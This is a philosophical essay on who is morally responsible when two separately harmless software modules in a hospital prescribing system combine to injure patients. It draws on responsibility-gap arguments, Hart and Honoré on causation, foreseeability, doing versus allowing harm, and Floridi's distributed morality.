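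The best case for premise 1 starts from the difference between a wrong and a misfortune. Calling something wrong implies that someone should have acted differently, and nobody can sensibly say that about an avalanche. Suppose the ten patients had reacted badly to a drug because of a gene that medicine had not yet discovered. They would have suffered just as much and had a strong claim to be helped, but nobody would have wronged them. People who have been wronged can also resent somebody and demand an apology. If misfortunes counted as wrongs too, such complaints would lose their meaning, and unlucky people would look for culprits who don't exist.

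Premise 2 is hard to dispute for components like A and B. When an integrator connects two programs with fixed rules, the result is a larger program with fixed rules. The pair therefore fails even Floridi and Sanders's weak test of agency, which requires a thing to be able to change its own rules. The interaction also isn't something the two makers do together. Two people who carry a piano downstairs both intend to move it, but A's maker may never have heard of B.

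The four-configuration test supports premise 3, because each module alone injures nobody. A's maker could test its filter for years without seeing an injury. Makers of general-purpose parts also can't know every way others will use those parts, and a rule requiring them to foresee every combination would stop them from selling anything.

Premise 4 rests on fairness. Two integrators might join A and B after identical checks, one for the hospital and the other for an eye clinic that never gives the three-monthly injection. Only the hospital's patients would be harmed. If neither integrator had any reason to think about long-acting drugs, blaming only the hospital's integrator would punish it for its customer's choice of treatments. The premise also protects people from being made scapegoats when an organisation needs to name someone to the press.

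All four premises are plausible, but the conclusion does not follow from them. Premise 3 describes only the building of the components, and people did other things before the first injury.

### Joining, releasing and failing to test

People joined A to B and released the pair for use on patients, and nobody tested it on the record of a patient with a long-acting injection. These are acts and omissions of agents, so they can be wrong under premise 1, whether or not joining the parts also counts as causing the injuries. In the run-time variant, no person joined the modules, but a developer still released software that would join them untested. Luciano Floridi has criticised standard ethics for covering only what individuals do intentionally. An agent-focused theory can at least cover everything they do, including what they do unintentionally. The main families of moral theory treat the joining,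 the release and the failure to test differently.

Kantians judge an act by the principle the person acts on. An integrator might follow the principle "I will connect modules that have passed their own tests, and save time by not checking what they do together." If every integrator did this, hospitals could no longer rely on the parts' test results as a reason to trust a system, and the integrator needs that trust to sell its product. Kant also forbids treating people merely as means, and patients who unknowingly serve as the first test of a combination have had no chance to agree to that role. On this view the integrator's fault is complete on the day of release, even if no one is ever harmed. Any injuries still affect what the integrator must answer for, because Kant held in the *Metaphysics of Morals* that bad results count against a person if the act was wrongful, but not if the person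 was only doing what duty required. Kantians have more trouble with an integrator that never thought of testing, since it is unclear what principle, if any, it acted on.

On a rights-based theory, joining the modules on a laboratory computer wrongs nobody, because it doesn't affect anybody's body or property. Releasing the system can violate rights, but philosophers disagree about when it does. If patients have a right only against injury, only the ten injured patients out of 50,000 have a complaint. If they also have a right against unjustified risk, every patient whom the system could have injured has a complaint, including those it didn't injure. That right can't cover all risk, or it would forbid driving to work. Whether a risk is justified depends partly on what the integrator did to reduce it. On most such theories, therefore, failing to test is not a separate violation, but it can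 make an otherwise permissible release impermissible.

Consequentialists judge acts by their results and see no basic difference between doing harm and failing to prevent it. Suppose the system prevents 40 injuries a year that doctors would otherwise cause through prescribing errors of other kinds. Even with the ten new injuries, releasing it is better than not releasing it. But connecting B to the unfiltered record would prevent the same 40 and cause none, so releasing the system as it stands is still the wrong choice if the integrator could have known of the alternative. A test would have revealed it. If the integrator beforehand saw a 2% chance that the pair would injure ten patients a year for five years, the expected number of injuries was

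0.02 × 10 × 5 = 1,

and a review that caught half of such problems would prevent half an injury on average. That is worth a week of an engineer's time. Consequentialists also regard the ten injuries as bad whoever or whatever produced them, so they already treat an interaction's effects as an object of moral concern, although they apply "right" and "wrong" to acts.

An agent-focused theorist of any of these kinds can therefore reject step 5 without giving up premise 1. Discussions of AI tend to overlook this possibility. Buddeberg (2026), in *Shared Responsibility for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, observes that these discussions focus on who is the author of an outcome and, to some extent, on who must justify it, whereas failing to test is mainly a failure in a duty of care. Step 5 still holds if the joining, release and testing were all blameless, and two well-known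 arguments suggest that advanced machines will make such cases common.

### How a responsibility gap arises

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Matthias begins from the principle that it is just to hold people responsible only if they had control, which for him includes knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose among alternatives. For ordinary machines, the operating manual determines who has control. The manual describes how the machine will behave, so operators accept responsibility for what the machine does when it behaves as described. If the machine behaves differently, responsibility returns to the manufacturer. Someone who burns down a house with a normal candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible.

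Matthias argues that machines that learn undermine this division because their rules change during use. He imagines a vehicle on Mars that chooses its route using stored pictures of the ground it has crossed and records of how difficult each stretch was to cross. It drives into a hole, although the operator on Earth didn't command it to. The programmer can reply that the method was suitable and correctly written, and that the vehicle relied on experience it gathered after landing. Other techniques weaken control further. Programmers can't tell from a neural network's connection weights what it has learned, and a system that learns by trial and error has to make some errors to improve. Matthias adds that society will not give such machines up, because simpler ones can't do the work. This leaves a growing class of harms over which neither the operator nor the manufacturer had enough control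 to be responsible.

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, reaches a similar result by elimination. An autonomous aircraft bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons, and does so for reasons of its own, perhaps to avoid the cost of guarding prisoners. A human who did this would face trial for a war crime. Sparrow considers three candidates for responsibility:

- The programmers may have warned the buyer that the weapon could attack the wrong targets. More importantly, an autonomous system can make choices that its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged, so blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.
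- The commanding officer ordered the mission, but if the machine really chose its own target, the officer did not control that choice.
- The machine cannot be responsible unless people could punish it, and they could not punish something that does not suffer.

Sparrow then adds the moral premise that a war can be just only if someone can be responsible for the deaths in it. He defends this premise on Kantian grounds, as the least respect one owes an enemy, and on consequentialist grounds, because nobody could prosecute war crimes if no one could be responsible for them. He concludes that deciding to deploy such weapons is wrong, so even an argument for a responsibility gap can leave people with a duty before any harm occurs.

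### When the parts have no autonomy

Both arguments depend on something that modules A and B lack. A's 30-day rule did not change between installation and the last injury, and B never chooses between courses of action. Matthias writes that programmers control every detail of traditional programs like these and are responsible for finding and fixing any error. That makes the developer responsible in the single-developer variant. His account fits the three-firm variant less well, because no programmer there controls every detail of the whole system. But under his rule about manuals, the integrator is responsible for a dangerous order if its manual promises that the system will check for conflicting drugs, just as a manufacturer is responsible for a candle that explodes.

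The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents Matthias's argument as one about complexity as well as control. Complexity plays a smaller part in his own text. He uses it to explain why nobody can supervise certain machines, such as sixteen lifts in a ninety-storey building, while they run, but he attributes the responsibility gap mostly to machines' ability to learn.

Sparrow's argument changes even more. He places the hard cases in a zone between full moral agents and things with little or no autonomy, and compares the machines in this zone to child soldiers, who make real choices but cannot bear the blame for them. Below the zone, he says, a thing can play only a causal role, and if anyone is responsible, it is the person who put it in that role. He also compares a weapon that is merely unpredictable to long-range artillery. Officers who order a bombardment don't know where every shell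 will land, but they accept the risk of stray shells when they give the order.

A system without any autonomy can still be too complex to predict. An integrator with 20 optional modules could assemble them in 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 ways, too many to test individually. The artillery comparison is weaker here, because gunners know roughly how often shells go astray, whereas the failure rates that Zhang and colleagues measured for combined revisions varied widely between tests. An integrator may therefore have no good estimate of its own system's failure rate. But people still make the decisions, even when they lack this knowledge. The integrator chose how many modules to offer and whether to release combinations it had not examined.

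A formal definition helps to show that developers rarely lack control over interaction harm. *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) counts agents as responsible for a bad outcome if they had an option that would have prevented it whatever everyone else did. In one of its examples, the fish in a river die only if two factories both pollute it. Either factory could have saved the fish by not polluting, so when both pollute, both are responsible. Interaction harm has the same structure, since A's maker, B's maker and the integrator could each have prevented the ten injuries by refusing to supply or join the modules.

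Gaps in this formal sense appear where no single party can prevent the outcome. A prisoner on death row might need the support of both a clemency board and the governor. If both refuse, neither could have saved the prisoner alone, and by this definition neither is responsible for the execution. The same gap arises in software when either of two modules is enough to injure the same patients. The run-time variant could also produce a gap, because if A's maker withdrew its filter, the selecting software might pick a similar one from the catalogue.

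The definition is too broad as an account of blame because it leaves out what anyone knew. It would make A's maker responsible merely because the maker could have kept a useful filter off the market. It also relies on the principle that people are responsible only if they could have done otherwise, which the philosopher Harry Frankfurt formulated and rejected in 1969. Still, the factory case shows that several parties can have complete power to prevent a joint harm. If none of them is to blame for the ten injuries, their excuse must be ignorance.

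### The denial of a gap

*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter in a Cambridge handbook, argues against the control condition. It holds that a person is responsible for an outcome if he or she helped to cause it, made a considered decision, and knew or should have known the relevant facts, even without control over events once they were under way. In the chapter's example, a driver with epilepsy has a seizure at the wheel and seriously injures a cyclist. The driver had no control over the car at that moment, but knew of the risk, weighed it and drove anyway. Commanders who deploy autonomous weapons and people who use self-driving cars are in the same position, because they know the kinds of accident that can happen even if they can't say when.

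A defender of the control condition can reply that the driver did have control, on the doorstep with the car keys in hand, so the example shows only that control can come earlier than the harm. Porter (2021) develops this idea in her doctoral thesis, *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems*. She argues that people who lack control over a harm may still control the risk of it, and she traces responsibility back to the decision to delegate a task to a machine. The people who design, approve and use the system all take part in that decision. On her account, the harm is attributable to all of them, but they are blameworthy only if they were negligent, left moral values out of their assessment of the risk, or imposed the risk for a purpose that did not justify it. In the hospital, the obvious people to assess in this way would be the integrator and the managers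 who let B place orders.

The comparison with epilepsy also allows some developers an excuse. The driver knew of a particular medical condition. An integrator that knows only that software sometimes combines badly is more like a healthy driver who knows that anyone can have a first seizure, and few people would blame that driver. The hospital's integrator is closer to the driver with epilepsy, because the modules themselves made the particular risk apparent. B checks the medication list because some drugs are dangerous together, so anyone connecting B to a list has a reason to ask whether the list is complete, and according to A's specification, A hides entries. The developer of the selecting software in the run-time variant had neither specification in mind and is closer to the healthy driver.

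The Cambridge chapter accepts that there may be a gap when nobody could foresee the consequences, but argues that this need not be a tragedy. If blame is meant to prevent harm, a technician can often repair the system instead, and if it is meant to affirm a victim's worth, a funeral can do that too. The first point fits the hospital well, since connecting B to the full record would stop the injuries whether or not anyone took the blame. The second point is weaker, because a funeral cannot tell grieving relatives who was responsible for a death and what that person's reasons were, which Sparrow holds they are entitled to know.

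Part of this dispute is older than AI. Oimann and Tollon, in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology* (2025), trace it to a disagreement about whether being responsible comes first or our practices of holding each other responsible do. On the first view, facts about a person's capacities determine when blame is correct. Premise 4, with its conditions of control and knowledge, belongs to this view, and Oimann and Tollon found no one who held the second view and also believed in a gap. Gaps are still possible on the second view, though. Small children would not become blameworthy just because most people began to blame them. Philosophers who start from practices usually add that a reaction must also be fitting, and it would be odd if a person's ignorance had no bearing on whether blaming them is fitting.

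### Too many responsible people

Maximilian Kiener argues in *AI and Responsibility* (2024) that harm from AI usually leaves an abundance of responsible people rather than a lack of them. He uses "responsibility" to mean answerability, so responsible people are those whom others can properly ask to explain and justify their conduct. He holds that people are answerable for a harm if they caused or contributed to it and had an obligation to guard against harm of that kind, even if they were not at fault.

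Kiener's model is a lorry driver, imagined by Bernard Williams, who takes every reasonable precaution and still hits and kills a child. It would be appalling if the driver shrugged and said that the death had nothing to do with him. Kiener explains this with an idea from the legal philosopher John Gardner, that a reason one fails to satisfy remains as a reason to do the next best thing. A parent who can't take the children to the beach today as promised should take them tomorrow, or at least apologise. The driver's precautions did not achieve their aim, so the next best thing he can do is answer to the child's family.

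One of Kiener's AI examples closely resembles interaction harm. Carol designs software that speeds up a self-driving car when the road looks clear, but it sometimes mistakes a gap in fog for a clear road. Dan, the owner, fits fuel-saving tyres that have less grip on wet surfaces. One foggy day the car speeds up, the tyres slip and the car crashes. Neither the software nor the tyres alone would have caused the crash. The example doesn't depend on the car having a mind, and the tyres are clearly not agents. Kiener holds that Carol and Dan are each answerable for the whole crash. A second contributor does not halve the first one's responsibility, though a smaller contribution may weaken the obligation to answer.

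Applied to a real product, this reasoning covers engineers, testers, regulators, consultants and users. Kiener says it is impractical to make them all answer for the harm, but arbitrary and unjust to pick out a few. Picking out a few may be less arbitrary and unjust than he suggests. He allows that it can be appropriate to approach those with greater responsibility first, and the ten patients would have a good reason to begin with the hospital, which treated them and can find out who supplied the system.

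Other philosophers deny that the lorry driver is answerable at all. David Shoemaker, for example, ties answerability to the quality of a person's judgement, and the accident reveals nothing bad about the driver's. A defender of the gap can also accept everything Kiener says about the driver and point out that blame is still missing. Kiener replies that a gap exists only where responsibility is both needed and absent. He doubts that blame would still be needed if people reliably explained themselves to those they had harmed, except where the explanations revealed a fault. That reply is persuasive for honest accidents, but the patients cannot know that theirs was one until someone has investigated.

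The obligation to guard against harm is the important part of Kiener's account for the five-step argument. He assumes that everyone involved in developing and using AI has a general obligation to guard against the risks normally associated with the activity, as well as more specific obligations that come with each role. This assumption is easy to accept for Carol, whose software controls a car's speed, but harder to accept for the maker of module A, who wrote a filter to shorten lists. If that maker's obligations covered only what A does by itself, the maker contributed to the ten injuries but had no obligation to guard against them, and Kiener's condition does not make the maker answerable. Whether responsibility is abundant in such cases therefore depends on whether a component maker's obligations extend to what the component does in combination with others.

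## Whether the developer's own act causes the harm

The five-step argument fails because people joined A to B and released the pair, and those acts can be wrong. But an act can be wrong without causing harm. For example, an integrator that sells an untested system to a hospital that never switches it on has been careless but has injured nobody. To blame the integrator for the ten injuries, and not only for carelessness, an agent-focused theorist has to connect them to the integrator's act. Between that act and an injury, a nurse gives an injection, a month passes, A hides the entry, a doctor records a diagnosis, and B orders the drug. One of these steps may mean that the integrator's act did not cause the injury.

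### How a later act breaks the chain

Every event has many necessary conditions. A fire set by an arsonist also needs oxygen, but most people would call only the arsonist's act its cause. H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré tried to state the principles behind such choices in *Causation in the Law* (1959, revised 1985), because they thought judges relied on the same ones. Summers (2018) picks out two of these principles in *Commonsense causation in the law*. People select as causes things that are abnormal in the circumstances, and they give a special place to free and deliberate human acts. Oxygen is normal in a house, so it is a mere condition of a fire there, but it could be the cause of a fire in a laboratory built to exclude it.

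The same principles limit how far an act's effects extend. Suppose a smoker throws a lighted cigarette into dry bracken, a breeze fans the flames, and the forest burns down. The smoker caused the forest fire, since breezes are ordinary in forests. Now suppose the flames are about to die out when a stranger deliberately pours petrol on them. Hart and Honoré hold that the stranger, not the smoker, caused the forest fire, even if the smoker wanted the forest to burn. In their words, "the free deliberate and informed act or omission of a human being" breaks the connection if that person means to exploit the situation. Lawyers call such an act a *novus actus interveniens*, a new intervening act.

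Not every later human act breaks the causal connection between an earlier act and the harm. MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture notes *Session 12 Hart and Honoré, selections from Causation in the Law* explain that people do not act fully voluntarily if they lack relevant knowledge, act under duress or have no fair choice. Hart and Honoré also make exceptions for some fully voluntary acts. Someone who leaves a car unlocked where thieves are common is still a cause of the theft, and someone who bribes another person to do harm is still connected to the harm.

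In the hospital case, nobody's act breaks the chain of causation. The doctor who records the diagnosis acts freely but doesn't know that the list is missing an injection. Module B doesn't know or intend anything, so its order is like the breeze that spreads a fire, not like a person pouring petrol on it. If a doctor did B's job instead, she might read the full record, learn of the injection, and order the conflicting drug because she wanted the patient dead. On Hart and Honoré's account, she would have caused the death, and the integrator that installed A would not. The integrator can never shift responsibility to B in this way, so the components' lack of agency seems to strengthen the case against the developer.

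The three-firm variant does contain a later free act, because the integrator chooses to join the filter to B after A's maker has sold it. But the integrator doesn't know about the conflict and so isn't trying to exploit it. Under Hart and Honoré's formula, the integrator's choice, unlike a saboteur's, doesn't release A's maker either, so A's maker needs some other defence.

### Whether human acts deserve special treatment

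A student in a class at Pomona College asked why Hart and Honoré didn't treat the breeze and the stranger alike. One could ask in both cases how normal the intervention was. People who pour petrol on burning bracken are rare, so the stranger would still break the causal chain. But on this test, whether B is an agent makes no difference. The integrator is a cause of the injuries because B places orders from the visible list every day, and the integrator would also be a cause if an ordinary, predictable human clerk did the same.

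Court decisions raise a similar doubt. *Novus Actus and Beyond* (2021) argues that the "free, deliberate and informed" formula fits many criminal cases badly. When a suspect uses a hostage as a shield and a police officer shoots the hostage, the officer's shot can be voluntary and careless enough to make the police liable, yet the suspect remains responsible. In the English case of *Wallace*, a woman poured acid over her former partner, who was left in constant pain and later obtained euthanasia in Belgium. His decision was considered and lasting, and his doctors acted deliberately. The Court of Appeal nevertheless let a jury decide whether she had murdered him, and told it to consider whether his suicide had been reasonably foreseeable at the time of the attack. The jury did not convict her of murder.

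If a later human act often fails to release the first person, then a human in B's place would not always have helped the integrator. B's lack of agency removes a defence that was less dependable than Hart and Honoré supposed. Their description of ordinary judgement has held up better. According to Summers, psychology experiments in which people pick the cause of an event in a short story support both principles, although the principles need refining. Such experiments can't show that people are right to assign causes as they do. Hart and Honoré left open whether, on reflection, anyone should want commonsense ideas of causation to govern responsibility.

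### Coincidence

A causal chain can also break without any agent intervening, which is a more serious problem for the case against the developer. In another of Hart and Honoré's examples, a man knocks someone to the ground, and at that moment a tree falls and kills the victim. The attacker caused the bruises but not the death. Neither the tree nor module B is an agent, so a developer could argue that the interaction between A and B was like the tree falling on the victim.

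MIT OpenCourseWare gives four conditions for a coincidence in Hart and Honoré's sense: the conjunction of events is very unlikely by ordinary standards, it matters to the outcome, nobody contrived it, and the events are independent of each other. When a falling rotten tree kills the victim of an attack, the death is not a coincidence if the attacker pushed the victim under the tree hoping it would fall, or if the victim knocked the tree over while falling.

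Conditions that already exist when someone acts don't break the causal chain, however strange they are. If the victim dies from a punch because of a rare heart condition, the attacker has killed him. *Causation Outside the Law* (Lipton, 1992) quotes a similar example from Hart and Honoré. If a careless driver injures someone and a tree falls on the victim on the way to hospital, the tree breaks the chain. But if the tree had injured the victim just before the car did, the driver would still be a cause of the death. Similarly, the drug from the injection is already in the patient's body when B places its order. The injection may have come after the system's release, but hospitals give injections as part of their normal work.

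The integrator could still object that only one patient in 5,000 suffers harm, which sounds unlikely enough. That is the risk to a single patient. If each of 50,000 patients faces it independently, the probability of a year without any injury is

(1 − 1/5,000)⁵⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ e⁻¹⁰ ≈ 0.00005.

Somebody will therefore almost certainly be injured. How unlikely a conjunction of events looks depends on how specifically it is described. A tree's fall on an exact spot at an exact second is more surprising than its fall in the same area at about that time. Hart and Honoré hold that the right description depends on how specific our interest in the outcome is. Someone deciding whether to release a prescribing system needs to know whether it will injure patients, much more than which patient it will injure or when.

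In the single-developer variant, the company deliberately put both modules in the same system, so their pairing was not a coincidence. That pairing led to the injuries, although the company did not plan them. The same is true of the integrator in the three-firm variant.

The makers in that variant have a better argument. A's maker didn't arrange for its filter to be used with B, which may not have existed when A went on sale, and the filter was unlikely to be paired with B in particular. But a company that shortens medication lists can expect a person or program to use the shortened lists to choose drugs, and B's maker can expect some lists to be incomplete. The defence of coincidence would be stronger if A's maker had written the filter to print wallet cards for patients, and an integrator had then used it to supply lists to B.

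Nobody arranged the pairing of A and B in the run-time variant. A catalogue of 200 modules contains

200 × 199 ÷ 2 = 19,900 pairs,

so any particular pair may be unlikely to run. Suppose, though, that one pair in a thousand is dangerous and that the hospital's software tries 500 pairs in a year. The probability that it tries at least one dangerous pair is about

1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.39.

The selections aren't independent either, since the software picks A and B for the same task. If someone held picnics under a row of dead trees and one fell on a guest, it would be odd to call that a coincidence, even though nobody chose the tree or the guest. The developer is in a similar position. A coincidence would be more like lightning corrupting a patient's complete record moments before B read it.

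Lipton doubts that coincidence is the right test. In a case that Hart and Honoré discuss, a driver speeds for a while, slows down, and later collides with a lorry at a junction. Without the earlier speeding, the driver would have reached the junction at another moment and missed the lorry. Yet the speeding didn't cause the collision, because it didn't make a collision at the junction more likely. How unlikely the coincidence was doesn't matter. Lipton proposes that a cause must significantly raise the likelihood of the effect and mark a difference between what happened and a contrasting case in which the effect didn't occur.

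Joining A to B passes the first part of this test because it raised each patient's risk from zero to one in 5,000. The second part helps explain why the two makers could blame each other indefinitely. In one of Hart and Honoré's examples, a drought explains why India had a famine this year and not last year, whereas a failure to store food explains why India had one and better-prepared countries did not. Similarly, A distinguishes this hospital from one that runs only B, and B distinguishes it from one that runs only A. Each maker can truthfully call the other's module the cause, depending on the comparison. The integrator can't shift the blame this way, because joining the modules is a difference in both comparisons.

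### Three levels of foresight

A person can cause harm without deserving blame for it. If smoking causes lung cancer, it did so before anyone suspected the link, including in people whose friends had innocently offered them cigarettes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* therefore treats foreseeability as a limit on responsibility that is separate from causation.

Foresight can nevertheless affect judgements about causes. Hart and Honoré describe someone who lights a fire after a reliable forecast that a hurricane will arrive within the hour. The hurricane is abnormal, but it doesn't break the causal chain. Lipton suggests that people judge whether an act made harm more likely against a background of accepted facts, which includes anything the person who acted foresaw. A developer who knew that an abnormal event was coming could not use it as an excuse.

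The word "foreseeable" covers very different states of knowledge. In the most specific case, the integrator foresees that A will hide the three-monthly injection and that B will then order the conflicting drug. If the integrator releases the pair anyway, without good justification, it is to blame for the injuries.

An integrator might instead foresee this kind of interaction but not the specific one that caused the harm. It might never have heard of three-monthly injections but understand that one module can remove information that another module's safety check needs. This is also enough for blame if the integrator took no reasonable precautions, because it knew what to look for. Suppose it has 20 modules, which make 190 pairs. If three shorten records and five others place orders from records, it has only 15 pairs to check for this problem, and in each it can check whether the first module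 ever removes something the second needs.

It is hard to decide how broad a "kind" should be. Legal theorists face the same problem when they hold people responsible only for the type of harm that their conduct made more likely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who wrongly blocks a path, so that a walker has to go along a canal. If a passer-by throws the walker in, it is unclear whether this is the same risk as falling in. For the hospital, "missing records of three-monthly injections" is too narrow, since it would excuse anyone who hadn't already found the fault, and "software problems" is too broad, since it would excuse nobody. A sensible kind is specific enough that the integrator would know what to check. Once the kind is settled, it is a poor excuse that there was more harm than expected. On the risk-based theories that the encyclopedia describes,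 a person at fault who expected one injury can be responsible for ten of the same type.

At the most general level, the integrator foresees only that some of its modules will interact. A professional integrator could hardly deny knowing this after the published experiments on combined software revisions. But this knowledge doesn't single out any of the 190 pairs, so by itself it supports only a duty to look for conflicts. If the integrator looks as carefully as anyone could reasonably ask and still misses the conflict, it isn't to blame for the injuries.

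A developer that never looks is to blame for that failure, but it is to blame for the injuries only if a reasonable search would probably have revealed the danger. In the hospital, comparing two short specifications would have led the integrator to ask whether A ever hid an active drug, so its ignorance would be its own fault. If only a year of use on thousands of patients could have revealed the conflict, the failure to look would still be wrong, but it would not explain why the patients were harmed. The developer of the run-time software starts with this general kind of foresight. Its duty to look may include preventing the software from using pairs that nobody has examined.

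### Letting oneself do harm

Many moral philosophers hold that doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it. In *Letting Climate Change*, Unruh contrasts someone who pushes a boulder onto a victim with someone who could stop a rolling boulder but doesn't. The integrator that releases A and B is more like the person who pushes the boulder, even though the harm occurs months later.

The integrator's failure to test the prescribing system could count as part of its doing harm, although it looks at first more like inaction. On an account by the philosopher Fiona Woollard that Unruh discusses, people do harm when a fact about their behaviour is part of the sequence that leads to it, and merely allow harm when the fact is relevant but not part of the sequence. A fact about what someone did not do can be part of the sequence if it goes against what people normally presuppose. Hospitals presuppose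 that a supplier has tested a prescribing system, so the integrator's failure to test could be part of the sequence.

The distinction becomes harder to apply after release. Suppose a pharmacist tells the integrator about the conflict at the end of June. If the injuries are spread evenly over the year, five patients have already been injured and five more will be unless somebody intervenes. If the integrator kept quiet, it wouldn't be releasing anything new, but it would be letting its earlier act injure more people.

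Unruh calls this letting oneself do harm and discusses an example from the philosopher Jason Hanna. Someone poisoned a teapot this morning, and the victim will drink from it this afternoon unless the poisoner warns them. If the poisoner can either warn the victim or save two drowning strangers, most people think the warning comes first. This makes letting oneself do harm seem worse than ordinary cases of allowing harm. But if two people are about to drink the tea, the poisoner must not run over a stranger, even if that is the only way to reach them in time. Letting oneself do harm therefore seems less serious than doing harm now. Unruh classes it as an unusual form of allowing harm, in which people have special obligations towards those they have put at risk.

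These obligations hold even if the first act was blameless. If someone else mislabelled a jar of arsenic as sugar, the person who innocently put it in the tea should still hurry back. An integrator that tested A and B with all reasonable care is in the same position at the end of June. It may deserve no blame for the first five injuries, but it now foresees this exact interaction and can be to blame for the next five if it does nothing. The obligations also don't require certainty. Unruh thinks a person who is only 75% sure that the powder was poison may still go back rather than save five strangers. One well-supported report of a suspicious injury would give the integrator a strong reason to investigate and warn the hospital before it had proof.

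Organisations can have such obligations even when their staff change. Unruh gives the example of a city council that bought cheap, faulty switchboards for its trains years ago and now refuses to replace them. The council lets itself do harm, whereas a pressure group that fails to campaign for new ones merely allows harm. Likewise, the integrator isn't excused if the engineer who joined the modules has left. A rival's engineer who noticed the conflict would also have a reason to speak up, but wouldn't have the integrator's special obligation.

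Software repairs can raise the same problem as the case of the stranger on the road. The integrator might want to release an untested fix overnight to rescue its existing victims. If the fix would endanger other patients, the integrator's obligation to those victims does not justify doing new harm.

Ingmar Persson objects that it may be self-indulgent to care more about the harm one does oneself than about equally serious harm from other sources. The objection has some force in the hospital case. Suppose, as before, that the system also prevents 40 other injuries a year, and that a safe correction will take a month. Switching the system off for that month would, on average, prevent about 0.8 injuries (10/12) but allow about 3.3 (40/12). An integrator that switched it off only to avoid causing harm itself would make the patients as a group worse off. A better option is to warn the hospital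 at once and have a pharmacist check B's orders against the full record until the correction is ready.

### Delegating to a machine that decides

Research on autonomous systems covers harm that is further from any human choice. In one of Porter's examples, care home robots adapt to residents' preferences when helping them to stand. A resident called Tom expresses his preferences in an unusual way while a lawnmower is running outside. The combination makes the robot pull too hard, and it hurts his shoulders and wrists. Hart and Honoré might well call this a coincidence, since Tom's way of speaking and the mowing are independent and their combined effect was very unlikely.

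Porter traces harm back to the decision to delegate, so her account still attributes Tom's injury to the people who designed the robot and put it to work. It does so even where the defence of coincidence might release them, and whether or not they are to blame.

The account assumes a machine with some independence. Porter describes machine autonomy as independence from direct human intervention, continuous oversight and explicit instruction. Module B has the first two, because it places orders without a doctor intervening or watching, but it lacks the third, because its rule determines every order in advance. Responsibility therefore doesn't have to be traced back past a decision made by A or B.

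If violating a right means breaching a duty, and machines that make decisions have no duties, it is unclear how a self-driving car could violate the rights of someone it runs over. Judith Thomson's theory of rights allows for violations without moral agency, but Jeff McMahan objects that a falling boulder can't violate anyone's rights. Agent-focused theorists can judge the hospital case without settling this dispute by asking whether the people who released A and B breached a duty to the patients.

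Porter requires that a risk serve a purpose that justifies it, and this requirement applies to these people even though the modules decide nothing. Sparing doctors from reading old entries is a reasonable purpose, but it didn't require hiding those entries from B.

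## Responsibility spread across a network

Suppose that everyone in the three-firm variant took reasonable care, and that no reasonable search would have revealed the conflict between A and B. An agent-focused theorist would say that the ten patients were merely unlucky. In *Faultless responsibility*, Floridi (2016) proposes that moral theory go further and treat every agent that contributed to such a harm as fully responsible for it by default, even if none of them did anything wrong.

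### Good and evil from neutral acts

The proposal applies to what Floridi calls distributed moral actions, which are morally good or evil actions that result from interactions that are each morally neutral, meaning they have no moral value or too little to matter. *Distributed Morality in an Information Society* (Floridi, 2012) explains the idea by comparing it to knowledge. One person knows only that either the car is in the garage or Jill has taken it, and another knows only that the garage is empty. Neither knows that Jill has the car, but together they have enough information to work it out.

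Most of the examples in the 2012 paper have good outcomes. The Co-operative Bank in Britain offered credit cards that earned a charity 25p for every £100 spent, plus small payments for new accounts. No single purchase made a noticeable difference to anyone, but the cards linked to Oxfam raised £3 million between 1994 and 2007. Harm can build up in the same way, as when herders each add one more animal to a shared pasture until the grass is gone.

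In these examples, many small contributions of the same kind add up until they pass a threshold, and no single one is necessary. The hospital's injuries, by contrast, require two contributions of different kinds, and removing either prevents all ten. The definition covers both patterns, so in this respect it is broader than interaction harm. But the definition applies only if the contributing acts were neutral. Ordinary moral theory can already deal with an integrator that wrongly joined the modules without checking them, so Floridi's proposal matters most when everyone was careful.

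Floridi thinks that standard ethics overlooks distributed moral actions partly because it assumes that neutral acts can combine only into a neutral result. The hospital's figures contradict this assumption, at least if one measures acts by the injuries they cause. He traces the assumption to a deeper one, that ethics is only about what people do intentionally. People can intend each cause without intending the joint effect. A's maker intends to shorten medication lists, and B's maker intends to automate orders. Together the two products injure patients, but it does not follow that either maker intends an injury.

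Floridi then argues that standard ethics aims mainly to give individuals the praise or blame they deserve. He says that blaming people for something they did not intend would be arbitrary and could not guide their choices. Since nobody intends a distributed moral action, he concludes, standard ethics holds nobody responsible for it and does not examine it further.

The point about intention is correct, but the conclusion doesn't follow from it. People blame careless drivers who never meant to hit anyone, and this isn't arbitrary, because drivers can respond to blame by taking more care. The argument is more convincing when no one was careless either.

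### Judging the condition of the patient

Floridi uses a finite state machine to show that moral judgement need not consider intentions. Such a machine, which can describe how a vending machine works, has a set of states, a set of inputs, and a rule that determines the next state from the current state and the input. His example has four states and three inputs, and he stipulates that the first state is evil, the fourth is good and the other two are neutral. An observer who sees only the states can then tell whether things have become better or worse, without knowing who supplied the inputs or why.

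A similar table can describe a hospital patient who receives the three-monthly injection. B's standard drug for the diagnosis in the last column conflicts with the injection.

| Current state | 30 days pass after a dose | Nurse gives the next dose | Doctor records the diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug active and on the list | Drug active but hidden | No change | No change, since B withholds the order |
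| Drug active but hidden | No change | Drug active and on the list | Patient injured |

The doctor does the same thing with the same good intentions in both rows, but the patient is harmed only in the second. We can call the injury bad without first finding a bad act.

Floridi distinguishes three things that ethics can examine: agents, their actions, and the state of whoever or whatever the actions affect. Virtue ethics concentrates on agents, Kantian and consequentialist theories concentrate on actions, and Floridi's own approach concentrates on what the actions affect. He compares these to judging the cook, the cooking, and the dish. In the earlier paper, he gives a practical reason for his approach. The systems that produce distributed moral actions might be "totally mindless", so talk of their intentions would be only a metaphor.

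The model assumes that someone has already decided which states are good and which are bad. This is not a problem in the hospital case, because everyone agrees that the injuries are bad. A bigger problem is that the inputs come from the nurse, the doctor and the calendar, and none come from the developers. The developers' specifications set the rules of the table. A's specification moves the system from the first row to the second after 30 days, and B's determines what happens after the diagnosis. Someone who looked only for the last input before the injury would find the doctor. We can use the state machine to evaluate a harm without mentioning intentions, but not to decide who should answer for it.

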